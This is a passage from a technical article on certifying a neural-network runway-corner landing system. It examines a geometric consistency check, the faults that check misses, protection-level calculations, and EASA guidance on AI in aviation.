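If the network's errors follow the stated bell curves, the mismatch s follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. The probability that a normal image exceeds a threshold t is then exp(−t/2). For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is −2 × log 0.01, or about 9.2. About 22% of normal images have a mismatch of at least 3, but only about one in 1,800 reaches 15.

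(The pseudocode in the 2025 paper appears to reverse the last step. It rejects an image when the probability density of s is high, which happens when the corners fit well. The accompanying text describes the correct comparison.)

The two spare measurements let us check the runway's shape. For a camera with known settings, any four image points that form a convex quadrilateral are an exact picture of some parallelogram. We can then check whether that parallelogram has right angles and the runway's length-to-width ratio.

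In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. This error gives the runway the wrong ratio, so no aircraft position fits all four corners. To test the check more widely, Valentin and colleagues moved the far end by 184 metres in every validation image and computed s again. The resulting mismatches were clearly separate from those of the unaltered images, which closely followed the theoretical distribution. The test covers only one kind and size of error, on otherwise normal images.

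### What the check misses

The check's power to detect errors depends on the view. Suppose a runway is 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, and the aircraft is 150 metres up and 1 kilometre short of it. The camera has a 25-millimetre lens and an image 4,000 pixels wide, and each corner coordinate has a σ of 1 pixel. Placing the far end 184 metres too close moves its corners 13 pixels down the image. The solver can fit that movement by putting the aircraft 2.4 metres too low and tilting the camera by 0.14 degrees. The only sign of the error is then that the far edge looks 4.4 pixels too wide.

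This raises the average mismatch from 2 to about 12, so a threshold of 9.2 catches the error roughly 60% of the time. If the operator allows only one false alarm in 100,000 images, the threshold rises to 23 and the check catches the error about 6% of the time. The same error would be easier to detect closer to the runway or on a shorter runway.

The check also depends on the stated uncertainties. If the real errors are 20% larger than stated, s is 1.44 times as large as it should be. A threshold meant to flag 1% of normal images then flags about 4%, and one meant to flag one in 100,000 flags 34 times as many as planned. Widening the stated uncertainties removes the extra false alarms but makes real faults harder to detect.

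More basically, the check gets worse as the corner errors become correlated, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge. If all four corners are 10 pixels too far to the right, the picture looks almost exactly like one from a camera turned by 0.08 degrees. The solver reports the wrong yaw, and the mismatch stays near zero.

Errors that two corners share can do more harm. In the same view, the runway's near edge is 368 pixels wide. If the network places both near corners 10 pixels too far out, the solver puts the aircraft 54 metres too close to the runway, while the average mismatch rises by less than 1. Glare or worn paint could easily affect both corners in the same way.

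Runways of different sizes can also have the same proportions, such as 1,500 by 25 metres and 3,000 by 50 metres. If the system uses the larger runway's dimensions when the camera is viewing the smaller one, all four corners fit and the estimated distance is twice the true one. The recorded ground positions of the corners can be wrong too. Bougacha and colleagues found that an open database of runway corners was usually off by a few metres, and by more where an airport had repainted its markings, so they had to correct the coordinates.

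### Protection levels

Passing the check therefore doesn't show that the position error is small. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the error could be even after a pass. A protection level is an error limit set so that the true error has at most a chosen, very small probability of exceeding it, even if the check has missed a fault. The system compares this level with an alert limit, the largest error tolerable for the manoeuvre. If the protection level is larger, the system counts as unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

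For each direction, such as sideways or along the runway, the protection level is

PL = g × λ + k × σ

The second term covers ordinary errors. σ is the standard deviation of the position estimate in that direction, and k is the number of standard deviations needed for the chosen probability. The first term covers a fault, meaning a corner error that doesn't follow the stated bell curve, such as one caused by misidentifying a corner. λ is the size, in units of mismatch, of the largest fault that the check may miss with more than an allowed probability. The slope g is the position error that a fault causes per unit of mismatch. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculate g for the worst possible fault, which changes the position a lot and the mismatch very little.

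Their case study uses the runway and camera described above. They allow a total risk of 1 in 100,000 that the error exceeds the limit without a warning, and the same rate of false alarms. They assume that each corner is faulty in one image out of 10,000. They assign half of the risk to ordinary errors, which gives k ≈ 4.6, and the other half, 0.000005, to faults. The probability that one of the four corners is faulty is about 0.0004, so the check can miss up to 0.000005/0.0004, or 1.25%, of faults. This gives λ ≈ 7.

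At a distance of 1 kilometre, the protection level along the runway was more than 400 metres. Ordinary errors account for less than 20 metres of this. The rest comes from the near corners, because the apparent width of the near edge almost entirely determines the estimated distance. If one near corner is 10 pixels off sideways, the estimate moves by 27 metres but the mismatch changes by less than half a standard deviation, so a very large fault can go unnoticed.

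At 2 kilometres, the protection level along the runway exceeded 700 metres. The sideways and height levels were between 24 and 52 metres. Since half the runway's width is 25 metres, these levels can hardly show that an aircraft is lined up with it. Two changes help a great deal:

- **Taking the orientation from another instrument.** With roll, pitch and yaw supplied, the levels at 2 kilometres fell to under 140 metres along the runway, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres in height.
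- **Locating more points.** With 20 points along the runway's edges instead of 4 corners, the level along the runway at 1 kilometre fell from over 400 metres to about 32.

The levels are also proportional to the corner uncertainty, so a network that is twice as precise halves them.

### What the limits take for granted

With four corners, the method can cover a fault in only one corner at a time, because the other three provide just enough measurements (six) for the six unknowns, while two would provide only four. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues leave out double faults because such faults would be very rare if corners failed independently. If each corner had a fault in 1 in 10,000 images, a double fault in any of the six pairs of corners would occur in about 6 images out of 100 million.

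The 184-metre error is a reason to doubt this, because the network misplaced the far end of the runway and so got both far corners wrong together. If paired faults like this occur in just one image in 100,000, and the check usually misses them, they can use up the whole risk allowance. Fog can also affect all four corners at once.

The fault rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Satellite navigation has historical records of satellite faults, but nobody has comparable statistics for networks that locate runway corners. The method also replaces the perspective calculation with a linear approximation around the estimated position. This approximation is reasonable for errors of a few metres, but less so for a 400-metre error at a distance of 1 kilometre. The case study is a simulation that uses no network or images. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues plan to test the method on LARD's real runway images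 and to measure the fault rate.

Klushyn and colleagues' work on another landing system supports some of this caution. They found that their uncertainties for the aircraft's position were less well calibrated than those for the runway corners. They attribute this to the linear approximation, which is poor at long range, and to small errors in the camera's assumed settings and mounting, which better corner estimates cannot correct. They conclude that a system needs further safeguards against unfamiliar conditions, such as monitoring its inputs or checking the consistency of its navigation data.

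### The system against the six criteria

The table judges the 2025 system by the evidence that Valentin and colleagues report.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The input contains what the prediction needs | No test with hidden corners or with pictures that show no runway | Untested |
| 2. The model recovers the features | Corner errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, but on images much like the training data | Partly met |
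| 3. It combines them correctly, even in new combinations | The solver applies the laws of perspective to any position and learns nothing from data | Met |
| 4. Retrained models agree | Three networks trained, but no comparison of their estimates for the same image | Untested |
| 5. The stated uncertainty is right | Corner uncertainties slightly too narrow on average, with no tests by subgroup or on unfamiliar images | Partly met |
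| 6. No outlier labels | The threshold comes from a formula, and the altered corners served only as a test | Met |

The verdict on Criterion 3 covers only the step from corners to position. The network might still misplace the corners when the aircraft has a large yaw at dusk, and the hold-out test for new combinations could show whether it does.

For Criterion 1, the check might flag a photograph of a cat, because four arbitrary points rarely have the proportions of a runway. But a network that has seen only runways might place the corners in a typical runway shape whatever the picture shows, and the check would then accept the photograph. Running the network on a few hundred pictures without a runway would show which happens.

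### What the geometry replaces

The thesis uses disentanglement to give each number inside the model a known meaning. In the 2025 system, the eight corner coordinates have known meanings from the start, and a person can check each one against the image. The solver replaces the simple prediction head. The system uses a single network, with the two spare measurements partly replacing the ensemble.

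These spare measurements exist only because the network outputs more numbers than the answer requires. A network that estimates offset and yaw directly gives two outputs for two unknowns. Any pair of values within the permitted range is possible, so even a very wrong pair doesn't look inconsistent.

The geometric check can detect errors that every network in an ensemble shares. If five networks have all learned to mistake a taxiway crossing for the end of the runway, they agree with one another, but the runway they predict has the wrong proportions. An ensemble can detect some errors that the geometric check misses. If five networks each shift all four corners by a different amount, each set of corners passes the check, but the five estimated orientations differ. The two methods would work well together, although the 2025 system uses only one of them.

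Valentin and colleagues suggest that the approach would suit a wide range of models. It requires a rule that doesn't depend on the training data and that wrong outputs are likely to break. For example, a program that reads invoices can check whether the amounts add up to the total. A program that locates the joints of a robot arm can check the distances between them, since the parts of the arm have fixed lengths.

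Many other tasks have no such rule. No law of geometry or arithmetic makes it impossible for a classifier to label a given skin lesion harmless, and the same holds for a predicted house price or a summary of a patient's notes. For these tasks, the builder has to rely on evidence from representations, ensembles and calibration tests, despite the gaps described under each criterion.

### What European guidance asks for

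In Europe, a landing system of this kind falls under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its 2020 roadmap, which Valentin cites, aimed for approval of systems that assist people by 2025 and for fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, lists the main steps since then:

- In March 2024, it published the second issue of its concept paper on AI, with guidance for systems that assist people or cooperate with them.
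- In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act.
- In June 2026, it released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for consultation. According to EASA, this also covers more advanced automation and further techniques such as reinforcement learning.

The 2025 specifications and the 2026 issue are proposals, so the framework for certifying such a system is still incomplete.

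EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within a declared operational domain, the conditions for which its developer intends it. The 2026 paper suggests that authorities could ask developers whether their validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones, and how they will detect falling performance or data drift once the system is in use. The paper does not prescribe methods.

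Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise the certification guidance as requiring the operator to monitor environmental conditions during operation and check whether they match the training distribution. The usual tool is an operational design domain, a list of permitted conditions such as altitude, lighting, rain, snow and fog. For example, a system might be allowed to run only between 10 am and 2 pm.

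Such a list is the kind of description the thesis called impractical, and it could still miss a smeared lens or a repainted runway. But other instruments can check many of the listed conditions without the network, an advantage the thesis doesn't consider. If the permitted domain excludes fog, an airport's visibility report is enough to rule out an approach like the foggy one at Charlotte (see Criterion 5).

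The list would exclude known bad conditions before the network runs, and the geometric check would catch corners that don't fit together. An unlisted condition that shifts several corners in the same direction could still pass both.

Developers also have to work out what a list of conditions implies for the network and its data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on this. A rule such as "clear weather" doesn't specify how many hazy images the training data should contain, or how much haze the system should accept.
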